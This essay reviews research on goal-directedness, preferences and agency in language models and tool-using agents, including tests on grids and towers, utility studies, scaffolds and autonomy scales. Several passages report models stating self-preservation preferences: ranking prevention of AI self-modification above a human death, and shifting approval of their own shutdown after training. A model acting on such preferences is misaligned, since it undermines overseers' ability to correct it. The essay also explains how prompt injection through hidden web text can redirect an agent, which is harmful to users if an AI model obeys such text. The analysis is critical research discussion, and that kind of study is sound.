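A model that makes a wrong move on the grid could have a mistaken picture of the grid rather than not be pursuing the goal, just as a driver with an outdated map may turn into a closed road while trying to reach the station. Behaviour alone often can't distinguish between these explanations. It also can't rule out that a system behaves well in a test for a reason that would not apply elsewhere.

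Arghal and colleagues therefore trained probes, like those used on Othello-GPT, to read the model's representation of the grid from its activations. The probes classified each square as open, a wall, the model's position or the goal. The better type of probe was right about 70% of the time. Its map was rough and often got the walls wrong, but it placed the model and the goal less than two squares from their true positions on average, even on the largest grids.

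Arghal and colleagues could then judge each move by the recovered map. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the recovered one, which suggests that many of the errors came from an inaccurate picture of the grid. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because two of the four possible moves often bring the model closer to the goal, so some wrong moves would be right on almost any inaccurate map. Overall, the recovered map fit the moves slightly less well than the real grid did (82.5% against 86.9%, averaged over grid sizes). The fit improved when they allowed for several likely positions of the goal, but this also makes it easier for a move to count as correct.

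Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once. Using activations from just after the model finished reasoning, it got the next move right 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Using activations from before the reasoning, it got the next move right less often but was better at predicting longer sequences. It got all of the first five moves right in 7.3% of runs, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. The model apparently had a rough plan before it began to reason, and reasoning then made the next move easier to recover from the activations and later moves harder.

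Editing Othello-GPT's internal board changed its moves, but the evidence that GPT-OSS-20B uses its map is weaker. Arghal and colleagues changed GPT-OSS-20B's moves only by replacing activations in every layer at once, either at the tokens that described the grid or at the token just before the move. Replacing everything the model has computed from the grid is close to showing it a different grid. The probes therefore support the claim that the model represents where it is going, but they do not yet show that the representation they found guides its moves.

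### Keeping to a goal despite setbacks

Everitt and colleagues added distractions to the harder tower tasks. The program replaced about one action in five with a random one, and each reply had a one in five chance of containing an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. No model built the towers perfectly under these conditions when it knew the heights, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still came close to full use of their abilities. This is some evidence that they kept to the task, but the score compares a model's performance with its own performance on the separate steps, so it does not isolate the effect of the distractions.

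A more direct test of persistence had the model build a tower from 15 blocks, which collapsed once it reached a certain height. The model could then rebuild it or give up. Apart from the Gemini models, those with higher goal-directedness scores also tended to build higher towers, which suggests that the two tests measure something in common. The useless key is evidence against persistence, because it distracted GPT-OSS-20B without any setback, simply by looking worth having.

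All of these tasks were short. Everitt and colleagues usually stopped a run after about a hundred steps, and the grids needed fewer. On a task that lasts for hours, the transcript may become too long for the model to process, and the scaffold then has to replace parts of it with a summary. If the summary leaves out the purpose of the task, the system may drift from its goal even though the model would have kept to it with the full transcript. Measuring how long a task a system can complete cannot replace a test of persistence, because the result also depends on ability.

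### Preferences among outcomes

The experimenters chose the goal in the tower and grid experiments. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked instead for values that nobody had assigned to the models. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and required them to answer only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions and presented each pair in both orders.

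They then tried to assign each outcome a utility, a number for how strongly the model favours it. Because the answers varied, they represented each utility as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if the mean for x is 1 point higher and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. No set of utilities would predict the answers of a model that chose haphazardly.

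The utilities fitted the choices of larger models better. Larger models were also less likely to choose A over B, B over C and then C over A. The largest did this in fewer than 1% of cases. Mazeika and colleagues could predict the utilities from the models' activations, with more success in larger models. On open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

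Some of the values were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although the model may deny this preference when asked directly. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems "in a meaningful sense". They found that the utilities changed little when they reworded or translated the questions, relabelled the options, or put long stretches of unrelated programming text before the questions.

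Critics have objected to the forced choice. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, report that the main findings do not replicate when models may also answer that they are indifferent. In an experiment described in *Mind the Gap* (2026), 24 models could also answer "equal preference" or "depends". Depending on the model, these made up 48.2% to 100% of the answers about stated preferences.

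Mazeika and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem. They found that some models always answer "A", or always "B", when they have no clear preference, and that the utilities fitted better when such cases were treated as ties by averaging over both orders. "Depends" may also be a sensible answer from someone with firm values. A doctor asked which of two patients to treat first may say that it depends, and still choose consistently when she has to. But if a preference appears only when the model has no other way to answer, it is weak evidence that the model wants anything.

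*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) poses a more serious challenge. It repeated the experiment with 50 outcomes and five models, but in some versions the model had to choose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The overall ranking of outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. Yet 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The rates at which models traded one outcome for another also shifted, and for the median pair of outcomes the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest.

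In a related experiment on preferences among countries, Trhlik and colleagues found that changing the context made a significant difference in 37% of comparisons for Llama 3.3 70B, while paraphrasing the question did so in only 10%. Mazeika and colleagues' checks were therefore useful but too narrow. Changing the language may also matter more than they found. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) reports that translating 18 dilemmas into English changed eight models' choice rates by 0.20 on average and reversed two to six of each model's answers.

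These findings are compatible with those of Mazeika and colleagues if the broad order of a model's preferences is stable and the finer details are not. Almost any human text implies that a nuclear war is worse than a small debt, so a model could learn this by learning what people value. The claims about whose lives matter more, or whether an AI would protect itself, depend on the finer details. Similarly, *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between being coherent about economic content and ignoring economically irrelevant features. A model could weigh risks and returns consistently and still be swayed by the label on an option.

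Trhlik and colleagues leave open why the answers change. The model's preferences may differ between contexts, or it may be predicting what readers of a school essay or a Reddit post expect. If each conversation is a separate agent, differing preferences need not contradict each other, but they would still undermine the claim that the model as a whole has one system of values.

### Can anyone measure goal-directedness?

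*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. On this view, a score shows only how well a system fits the formal description researchers chose for it.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue, in part, that goals have no definite level of detail. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese or any food, and it may want to eat it now or store it for later. Experimenters can reply that they can distinguish these goals by changing the situation, for instance by offering bread. The observer's purpose determines which finer distinctions she can ignore, just as it determines her choice of reference frame. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that goals become harder to distinguish outside simple settings. For example, a programming agent that wants its code to work and one that wants it to pass the tests behave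 alike until a test is faulty.

Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that researchers can find goals inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained another network to identify the task from the weights, but it did no better than chance. They conclude that different networks can realise the same goal in so many ways that there is nothing common to find. This is a good reason not to expect a probe trained on one model to work on another. It is less of a problem for Arghal and colleagues, who trained and used their probes on a single model and read its activations instead of its weights.

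Another objection is that part of a goal may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse may learn to find cheese by looking for anything yellow, so that nothing inside it represents cheese itself. This objection also applies to the probes on the grid, which do not show whether the model was heading for the goal or just for the symbol that marked it.

Rajcic and Søgaard's last worry is about other agents. If two mice compete for the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and calculating the best strategy quickly becomes impractical. This affects any score that compares a system with ideal behaviour. Experimenters could still change the situation and test whether a supposed goal predicts the response, but they would not have an exact score.

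Rajcic and Søgaard concede that the method of Everitt and colleagues could in theory handle some of their odd cases. For example, a stone that supposedly craves cheese cannot move, so even its full ability would achieve nothing. They also accept that the measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only in suitable settings. They propose observing agents in realistic simulations, though they admit that people may soon use the agents in ways the simulations did not cover. This position is more moderate than their title suggests, and it is compatible with the experiments on towers and grids, as long as nobody treats a score as a fixed property of the model.

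### Assigned goals and a model's own goals

When experimenters assign a goal, they know what counts as success and can check whether the system still achieves it when the route changes. GPT-OSS-20B still achieved its goal on the rotated grids and with the locked door, which is good evidence of goal-directed behaviour in the interpretationist's sense. The results with the towers show that such behaviour comes in degrees and that a model can do less towards a goal than it is able to.

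If a model had a goal of its own, researchers would have to guess it before they could apply the formula of Everitt and colleagues, which requires a definition of success. The experiments give a few hints of behaviour that nobody requested, but each has a simpler explanation. The models that measured too little may have learned to be brief, and the model that collected useless keys may have been repeating a pattern from texts about games.

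The most striking hint of a self-preservation goal comes from Trhlik and colleagues' results for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When writing a school essay, the model ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three contexts. A lasting goal of self-preservation should not depend so much on the kind of text the model is writing. The model also only stated a preference and did nothing to prevent a modification.

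Better evidence would be a model that brings about the same unrequested result in many unrelated tasks, by whatever means each task allows, even when this worsens its performance on the assigned work. To test for this, experimenters could extend the experiment with the key by moving the key further from the path, replacing it with a coin or a lever, and telling the model plainly that the object is useless. If the model then stopped collecting such objects, a mistaken belief about their use would explain its earlier behaviour better than a desire to have them.

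## What web access and tools change

The language models that stacked blocks and crossed grids did so by sending text commands to a program, which worked out the results and returned them as text. A model that books flights or deletes files works the same way, except that the program controls something real. People disagree about whether this connection can turn a system that was not an agent into one. The answer depends on what the connection adds, and "tools" can mean several different things.

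### How a tool call works

A language agent goes through the following steps:

1. The scaffold assembles the model's input, which consists of the developer's instructions, a description of each tool and the format for using it, and the user's request.
2. The model produces text. If part of the text follows the format, for instance the name of a search tool and a query, it is a tool call.
3. The scaffold recognises the format, runs the search and adds the result to the text.
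4. The model receives the whole text again, including its own call and the result, and continues from there, perhaps with another call.
5. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer or the scaffold stops it, because it has reached a limit on steps, time or money or because a person has to approve the next step.

*Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), a paper on models for 3D printing, describes a common version of this loop in symbols. At step t, the model draws its next action aₜ from the probabilities π(aₜ | cₜ), where cₜ is all the text so far. The scaffold returns an observation oₜ, and the action and observation are added to the text for the next step. The model can also write a "thought", which only adds to the text. To submit its answer and end the loop, the model chooses the action "finish".

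Information from a search is available to the model only in the text it reads. The scaffold puts web pages into the same text as the user's request, so the model may follow a sentence on a page that someone wrote to look like an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

### From browsing to training on tools

In *WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 to answer questions by typing commands to a text-only web browser. The training used contractors' demonstrations and their comparisons of answers. The models could search, follow links and quote passages, but they could not fill in a form or buy anything.

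*ReAct* (2022) mostly did without special training. Its prompts contained a few worked examples that alternated written reasoning with actions, and the model continued the pattern. The method counts anything the model writes as an action, alongside the actions it can take in its surroundings. A thought such as "this article gives no date, so I should look up its author" changes nothing outside the text, but it becomes part of the input the model uses to produce its next action.

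*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes this explanation of the method's success. On tasks like those in AlfWorld, a text game about household chores, the models did well because the examples closely resembled the task, and even replacing words with synonyms affected the results. If that is right, a transcript that reads like deliberation is weak evidence that deliberation produced the action.

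Language models that could use tools reached the public in 2023. Researchers at Meta had just built Toolformer, a model that learned when to use a calculator, a calendar or a search engine. They had the model insert tool calls into existing texts, then trained it on the calls whose results made the following words easier to predict. OpenAI then gave ChatGPT plugins, which let it use other companies' services. Auto-GPT, a free program, ran GPT-4 in a loop in which the model set its own next steps. Barandiaran and Almendros list several similar projects from the same spring. In November 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common format that lets a developer describe a tool once for use in many scaffolds.

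Developers also began using reinforcement learning to train models on tasks that require tools, as OpenAI did with o3, a reasoning model it released in 2025. On the learning account of agency, this matters more than the earlier steps, because the model learns from the results of its own tool calls.

By 2026, tool use was a standard part of a scaffold. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) lists it alongside planning, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. Researchers can switch each of the five on or off, which gives 32 systems around the same model. Readers can therefore learn little about what a particular system can do from the phrase "a model with tools".

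### Cancelling a subscription

For the debate about agency, it is more useful to separate what the software makes possible. There are five such additions:

- reading current information
- changing things outside the conversation
- seeing the effects of its outputs
- keeping notes from one session to the next
- continuing without a new prompt

Suppose a user discovers that she is paying for two subscriptions to the same music service, one of them a forgotten account under an old email address. She asks a chat model without tools to help her cancel the duplicate. It can explain how to tell the two accounts apart, list the usual steps and draft a message to customer service. But its instructions may describe an outdated menu, and it can't look at her accounts. She has to cancel the subscription herself, and the model gets no information about the result unless she reports back.

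A model with search can find the company's current instructions and detect that the cancel button has moved, but it still can't change anything in her accounts. Search also already gives the model some feedback on its own outputs, because if a query brings up the wrong company, the model can use those results to try a different query.

With access to the accounts, the system can do the whole task. It logs in to both, sees that one contains her playlists and that nobody has used the other for fourteen months, and cancels the unused one. The site offers three months at half price, and the system declines. It then checks the account page, which shows an end date of 30 June. It could also have cancelled the account with the playlists by mistake, whereas with either of the other systems, she would have had to cancel it herself.

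A system that can click on a web page can't necessarily read what happens next. It could send a cancellation email, for example, and never receive the reply. Seeing results matters because it lets a system correct small errors, which otherwise add up over a long task. Barandiaran and Almendros imagine a system that designs and carries out a cake recipe with 98% accuracy but still ends up with eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. If a task has 50 steps, each with a 98% chance of going right, and any unrepaired error makes the task fail, a system that repairs nothing has about a 36% chance of success (0.98⁵⁰). If it notices and repairs nine out of ten errors, its chance rises to about 90% (0.998⁵⁰).

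The user may still find another charge in July. If the scaffold has saved a note that the system cancelled the account on 3 June, a new session can work on the problem without her explaining it again. If the scaffold also starts the model on the first of every month, the system can find the charge and complain to the company before she notices. The initiative here comes from the timer that starts the model, which can be an ordinary one.

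The additions affect the accounts of agency in different ways:

| Addition | Beliefs, desires and intentions | Self-maintenance | Learning from one's own actions | Predicting behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading current information | Beliefs can be up to date | No condition affected | None by itself | More situations in which to test a supposed goal |
| Changing things outside | Intentions can lead to more kinds of act | Slightly more asymmetry | Outputs affect later inputs, which training can use | A goal can show itself in what the system brings about |
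| Seeing effects | Beliefs about whether a plan has worked | More asymmetry | Supplies the information that training needs | The system can adapt when its actions have new effects |
| Keeping notes | Plans can outlast a conversation | More asymmetry; perhaps something like a habit | Changes behaviour but not the weights | A goal may predict behaviour across sessions |
| Continuing without a prompt | Plans can wait for the right moment | More asymmetry | None by itself | A goal may predict behaviour when nobody is asking |

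The entries in the self-maintenance column all concern whether the system is the source of what it does. None of the additions makes the system produce itself or gives it a stake in the result, with the doubtful exception of a habit that sustains itself through notes. In the learning column, giving a finished model access to an account adds nothing to its history of learning, though the same access during training might add a great deal.

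### Does the assembled system become an agent?

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that a language agent can have beliefs and desires because of how its parts work together. They say that a language model by itself reasons well but cannot form memories or carry out long-term plans. The scaffold adds these abilities by storing observations, goals and plans as sentences and determining how the model uses them.

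Their main example is the virtual town that Park and colleagues built. Each character's program records what it observes as English sentences in a "memory stream". The stream soon becomes long, so the program prompts the model to rate each memory's importance and pick out the relevant ones. It also prompts the model for general conclusions, for instance about the character's values and relationships, and for a daily plan, which can change as events unfold. The character who planned the Valentine's Day party worked the other residents' suggestions into the arrangements.

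Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the best candidate for a character's belief that the café is closed is the sentence "The café is closed" in its memory stream, and the best candidate for a desire is a sentence that begins "You desire that". They then apply several theories of the mind, including that of the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who held that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The party planner seems to have such a disposition. An interpretationist will also conclude that the planner wants a party, because little else connects its many conversations.

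Representationalism is usually harder to satisfy, because it requires evidence about internal states. Jerry Fodor, its best-known defender, required states that can be true or false, that cause behaviour, and that largely obey the generalisations of everyday psychology. A language agent's files contain sentences that anyone can open and read, whereas nobody has found sentences in a human brain. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that language agents think in English.

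They acknowledge that some theories give a different answer. Eric Schwitzgebel counts dispositions to have certain experiences as part of a belief, so on his view a system without experiences would be at most a borderline believer. A theory that defines beliefs by the details of human psychology might exclude language agents altogether. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, a paper on AI safety, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say their argument requires only that language agents behave as though they had beliefs and desires, though both writers are sympathetic to the stronger claim that language agents actually have them.

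Tools and notes don't create an agent by themselves. Suppose a programmer writes a fixed script that opens the music service's site on the first of every month, cancels the second plan on the list if there is one, and records the date in a file so that it never does this twice. The script browses the web, changes something outside itself, keeps notes and needs no prompt. But if the site lists the plans in a different order, the script cancels the wrong one. We can predict this mistake from the script's rule, but not from a goal of cancelling the duplicate plan.

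Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini can agree, because the script does not reason from stored beliefs and desires. In a language agent, however, the model does this reasoning. A chat model can also write a plan early in a long conversation and follow it later, and within that conversation it makes little difference whether the plan is in a file or further up in the transcript. The scaffold makes the plan last longer and gives the model more ways to carry it out and more opportunities to correct it. But if the model could not already act on a plan, storing the plan in a file would not enable it to.

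A stored sentence may also fail to work as a desire. As *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out, nothing in an agent's storage can constrain its next action unless it reaches the model's input. If an agent is supposed to care about privacy, some text about privacy has to be in the input when the model produces the action. Even then, the model's training may override the text, so a model with "You desire to insult every visitor" in its input may still be polite.

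Experimenters can easily check this by editing the file. If they replace the party planner's goal with that of spending a quiet evening at home, the character should stop sending invitations and decline other people's. This is the same kind of test as changing a square on Othello-GPT's internal board, but it requires no probes. If editing a sentence changes the system's behaviour in this way, the sentence helps cause that behaviour. Butlin's objection that goals simply fixed by designers are not desires still applies, so there is a stronger case that the assembled system has beliefs and plans than that it has desires of its own.

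### Do tools only extend a model's reach?

Some people think that tools only extend a model's influence, since text has always had effects by getting readers to act. A letter can cancel a subscription just as a click can. Barandiaran and Almendros describe an argument of this kind, though they do not accept the theory behind it. A person who reads that it will rain infers that she should take an umbrella. A model can't pick up an umbrella, but it can make the same inference and then message its owner or signal a car to close its windows. If agency consists in making such inferences, it doesn't matter how the result is carried out.

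According to Davidson's theory, an event is an action because of what caused it. A pianist does not become more of an agent when a radio station broadcasts her concert. Likewise, tools that only multiply the effects of a model's outputs would not turn those outputs into actions.

A user could follow every instruction in a chat model's output. If the instruction is to open her account settings, she opens them and types out what she sees. If it is to press the third button, she presses it and reports what happened. She also keeps a diary of these sessions and pastes it in every morning without being asked. Together, she and the model have all five additions without any software tools, because she does what a scaffold would do. If account access would make the system an agent, it is hard to see why her help would not. One important difference is that she remains an agent herself and could refuse,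 so what she does is at least partly her own action.

Now suppose she obeys but never reports back. The model can still bring about changes, but it gets no information that the third button now deletes the whole account, so it will keep recommending that button. Without feedback, it can't adapt in the way Kenton and colleagues require. The argument about reach leaves this out because it covers only the effects of a model's outputs.

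A model that can call only a calculator gets feedback but can change almost nothing outside the conversation. It submits 47 × 83, receives 3,901, and uses the number in its next line. If it calls the calculator only because it was prompted to, the learning account gives no reason to consider it more of an agent than before. But if reinforcement taught it to make such calls because they led to correct final answers, each call is valuable only for what it makes possible, which is what Butlin requires. By his standard, using a calculator in this way could be better evidence of agency than using a bank account on the instructions of a prompt.

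### Is the system stable enough to be an agent?

*Position*, by Elija Perrier and Michael Timothy Bennett, argues that tools do not correct a language model's flaws. It lists four features of the underlying model that remain in every scaffold: the model retains nothing between calls, its outputs are partly random, small changes in wording can alter them greatly, and everything reaches it as text. Perrier and Bennett argue that an agent must be identifiable, continuous within a session, persistent across sessions, and consistent, and that the four features undermine all of these conditions.

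Perrier and Bennett regard memory as "just another form of context", so the next output can still contradict the record. Memory can also make it harder to identify the agent. If two language agents use the same model and share some of their notes, it is hard to say whether they are two agents or two views of one. Tools raise similar problems, because several agents can share them and it may be unclear where an agent's own code ends and its tools begin. Perrier and Bennett grant that tools have one advantage for identification, since each call leaves a record that an investigator can follow.

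In *Agent Identity Evals*, Perrier and Bennett (2025) tried to measure these properties. Their agents were based on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and had profiles with a name, a role and other attributes. They questioned the agents throughout a conversation. For example, to test continuity, a researcher can tell an agent that its number is 2934 and ask for the number three turns later. The agents then completed plans by choosing a tool for each stage, while a second model added irrelevant text to their instructions. A third model compared the plans with an ideal answer.

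The agents scored 0 on identifiability in all five experiments because they did not reliably state their assigned name and role. They also scored 0 on consistency in the experiment that tested whether they answered reworded questions the same way. Continuity within a session was often perfect, particularly when the agents had tools. They also planned well with tools, although their choice of tools and descriptions of the stages were often only moderately good.

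These results do not clearly support the claim that an unstable identity prevents agency. Perrier and Bennett themselves observe that poor identifiability did not always prevent good planning. In one experiment, attributes such as an agent's role and version number had shifted considerably by the sixth turn, while its directive had stayed fairly stable. In another, agents scored perfectly on persistence whether or not they could retrieve stored text, but those with retrieval made worse plans, so having the right information in storage is evidently different from using it well.

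The experiments were also small, and the model is now old. Every identity score in the summary table is exactly 0 or 1, which suggests that each is based on few questions or a very strict standard. Perrier and Bennett accept that a less strict measure might find some identifiability, and they recommend simpler questions.

A more basic problem is that one can act without knowing one's own name. A man with severe amnesia may give a different name every morning and still make breakfast, turning down the heat when the toast starts to smoke. He would be a bad choice for a job that depends on keeping promises, though. *Position* has a stronger argument when it warns against relying on language agents for that kind of work, since a promise requires someone who will still be bound by it next month.

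Dealing with the world through text doesn't rule out agency either. People who play chess by post exchange only descriptions of moves, but they are certainly playing chess. Sensitivity to wording is a more serious problem, because a system that abandons its goal when someone rephrases an irrelevant sentence held that goal only weakly. But this sensitivity is a matter of degree, and researchers can measure it for a particular system, as they did when they rotated the grids.

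*Position* considers the objection that people and companies change too. It replies that a person persists however others describe her, a company persists through stable legal practices, and a conventional program persists through its code, whereas a language agent depends on descriptions that can shift its behaviour. This difference is real, but the company example suggests a remedy. The law keeps a company the same through fixed records and rules about who may change them. A scaffold could protect an agent's goals and notes in much the same way, and the agent would then be stable to the extent that the model followed them.

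### Where the agent ends

Suppose the provider replaces the model while the language agent is waiting for the music service to confirm the cancellation. The new model reads the notes, finds the confirmation email and finishes the task. An interpretationist can predict the behaviour before and after the change from a single goal, and so has good reason to treat the old model, the new model and the files as one system. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's account of belief also supports this, because the sentences in the files are still there. However, they also compare the model to the agent's cerebral cortex, which suggests that the agent does not survive the change, since few people would think that a patient had survived the replacement of her cortex because her diary was intact.

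When one model takes over a task from another halfway through, the learning account explains the first half of the work by the first model's training and the rest by the second's. Similarly, a nurse who takes over at the end of a colleague's shift reads the chart and continues the treatment, but she is a different person. The fact that a task continues therefore doesn't show that the same agent is carrying it out.

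The effect of replacing the model also depends on how much of the aim was in the notes. If the music service repeats its half-price offer and the new model accepts it when the old one would have declined, part of what guided the system was in the old model. If both would decline because the notes mention that the user wants only one account, the replacement has made much less difference.

Asking the model whether it is still the same agent would not settle this, because a little training can change its answer. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five models on short conversations that defined what "I" refers to. Some versions learned that they were their weights, others that they were one running process, their goal, their preferences or their family of models. The training texts contained no wishes or value judgements. Before this training, fewer than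 1% of the models' answers treated an exact copy running elsewhere as the model itself. Afterwards, the figure was 70% for versions that identified with their weights and 0% for those that identified with one running process.

The training also affected the models' answers about what should happen to them. When Hao and Ho proposed shutting a model down and giving its work to an unrelated system, versions that identified with their goal approved in 52% of their decisions, compared with 18% for versions that identified with their weights and 5% for those that identified with a running process. These were choices in written scenarios, so they may not predict what a model would do with real tools. But they show that training on 1,200 short conversations can change where a model's answers place its own boundary, so those answers are poor evidence of where the boundary is.

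In another version of the experiment, models were taught that they were their weights "together with the tools, access and memory" they act through. When they had to choose three of six things to carry over to a new deployment, they included their tools in 74% of answers, compared with 81% before the training, so learning to count tools as part of themselves had not made them more likely on average to keep them. A model may choose to keep a tool simply because it is useful, just as a carpenter can insist on taking her saw to a new job without thinking of it as part of herself.

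Philosophers were debating whether a notebook could be part of a person's mind long before language agents existed. In "The Extended Mind" (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down everything he needs to remember. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address as automatically as other people recall it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because he always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts what it contains.

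By this standard, there is good reason to count a file of goals that the scaffold puts into every input as part of the agent. There is less reason to count an archive that the system rarely searches, and almost none to count the music service's website. A shared file is harder to classify because two systems may rely on it equally. We could say that the systems share a part, as two departments of a company might share a budget, without concluding that they are a single agent.

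We can also ask what would happen if someone changed the item. Changing the note "cancel the account without playlists" to "keep both accounts" gives the system a different aim, while moving the cancel button only changes how it pursues the same aim. This suggests counting the notes that set the aim as part of the agent and the website as part of its surroundings. An engineer who wants to know why a system keeps cancelling the wrong account can use this distinction to decide whether to correct the notes or the connection to the site.

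Prompt injection blurs this distinction. If the website contains a hidden sentence saying that the user has decided to keep both accounts, and the model treats it as true, then text from the surroundings has changed the aim as effectively as an edit to the notes would. False messages can mislead people too, but people don't usually mistake a sentence on a website for their own earlier decision. To help protect the system's aims from what it reads, a scaffold can label the source of each passage, and developers can train the model to give web pages less authority than the user's instructions.

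## How much deployed systems do on their own

A company that connects a language agent to its customers' accounts can make it ask before every change or let it work unattended all night. The model, notes and tools may be identical in both cases, so both systems will have the same status under most theories of agency. They differ in autonomy, which engineers were grading long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own AI agents by risk, traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely controlled undersea machines. The car industry's levels of driving automation are a more familiar example.

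### Three scales

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapt the car industry's levels and add three more dimensions. They rate a system from 0 to 5 on each of the following:

- **Autonomy** is the capacity to act without outside direction. At level 2, a person has to stay engaged and be ready to take over at any moment. At level 3, the system does most tasks by itself but relies on a person for critical decisions. At level 5, it does everything without oversight.
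- **Efficacy** depends on how much the system can change its surroundings and on how much those surroundings matter. The same degree of control counts for least in a simulation, for more where the system acts through people, and for most in the physical world.
- **Goal complexity** ranges from one goal with a direct route to many subgoals that the system has to balance and put in order. At level 5, the system also generates goals of its own.
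- **Generality** ranges from a single task, such as one board game, to everything people can do with their minds.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give a Waymo driverless car 4 for autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity, but 2 for generality, because it can only drive. ChatGPT-3.5, a chat model without tools, gets 2 for autonomy and efficacy and 3 for goal complexity and generality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model rated with tools such as browser control, gets 4 for goal complexity and 3 for the rest. It also reasons better than ChatGPT-3.5, so the comparison does not show how much the tools add. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not require an agent to have mental states like a person's, so someone who denies that Claude has beliefs or desires can accept all four ratings.

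Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade only autonomy, which they define as the extent to which a system's design lets it operate without its user's involvement. They name each level after the user's role:

1. **Operator.** The user plans and directs the work, and the system helps on request.
2. **Collaborator.** Both plan and do the work, and the user can take over at any time.
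3. **Consultant.** The system leads and asks the user for expertise and preferences.
4. **Approver.** The system turns to the user only when it is stuck or needs permission for a consequential step.
5. **Observer.** The user can watch the system or switch it off, but cannot otherwise influence it.

Feng and colleagues show that the level of autonomy is a design choice by imagining a system with a fixed model and fixed tools, whose user wants to understand how generative AI has affected the American economy. At level 1, the system suggests search terms and summarises what the user is reading. At level 4, it finds the studies, picks a dataset and analyses it, and contacts the user only to get a password or confirm the format of the report. A simple system that does calculations in the background all day can therefore have much more autonomy than a very able one.

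The proposed test of autonomy fits this idea less well, because it measures how much autonomy a system can handle, which may differ from how much it has. A tester has the system try a set of tasks alone, then repeats them with more and more help until the system reaches a chosen success rate. The least help needed to reach that rate determines the system's level. If the developer installed a better model and changed nothing else, the system would need less help and might move up a level, even though its design still gave the user the same role.

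Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, think existing tests of AI agents confuse agency with intelligence, so they propose measuring agency separately, on three dimensions. Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps its preferences and ways of deciding across tasks. Independent operation is how far it proceeds on reasonable assumptions instead of asking for clarification. Goal persistence is how steadily it pursues a goal when its first attempts fail.

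Boddy and Joseph propose training probes to read each dimension from a model's activations, then controlling the dimension with a "slider" that replaces the activations h with h + αv, where v is the direction associated with, say, persistence. The software adjusts α until the probe gives the desired reading between −1 and 1. Boddy and Joseph have not yet tested the proposal. As in the experiments with towers, persistence may be hard to separate from ability, and a probe trained on cases in which a model gave up early could end up detecting ability.

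### One coding assistant, three answers

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would get quite different descriptions on the three scales. Its default settings require the user to approve each action, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), but users can switch to automatic approval. Suppose a programmer asks it to find out why an online shop's checkout page is slow and to fix the problem. It reads the code, times each step, rewrites a database query, and tries something else when a test fails. If we apply the definitions to this example, the ratings are roughly as follows:

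| Scale | User approves each action | Automatic approval |
|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Autonomy 2, efficacy 3, goal complexity 4, generality 3 | Autonomy 3, the rest unchanged |
| Feng and colleagues | No clear level: features of 1, 2 and 3 | Level 3 or 4, depending on how often it asks |
| Boddy and Joseph | Fairly high persistence; independence disputed; rigidity unknown | High independence, the rest unchanged |

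Automatic approval raises one of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four ratings by a point. It matters much more on Feng and colleagues' scale, where the default setting does not fit any single level. Under that setting, the assistant plans the repair and works out how to do it, as at level 3, but needs permission to change a file, as at level 1. The programmer can also take over and finish the repair herself, as at level 2.

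Under the default setting, the assistant's independence on Boddy and Joseph's scale depends on whether we measure the model alone or the model with its scaffold. The scaffold generates the request for approval, and the model itself may have no tendency to produce one. Probes that read the model's activations might therefore give the same measure of independence under both settings, even though the programmer has far more control under the default.

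The efficacy rating is also hard to assign because a live web server doesn't fit any of the environments Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish, which are simulated, physical, and "mediated" ones, where people carry out what the system suggests. If the assistant breaks the checkout page, customers cannot pay, and nobody had to act on its advice. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel deal with the same problem in Claude 3.5 Sonnet by treating it as a system that works mainly through people but can also affect the world more directly.

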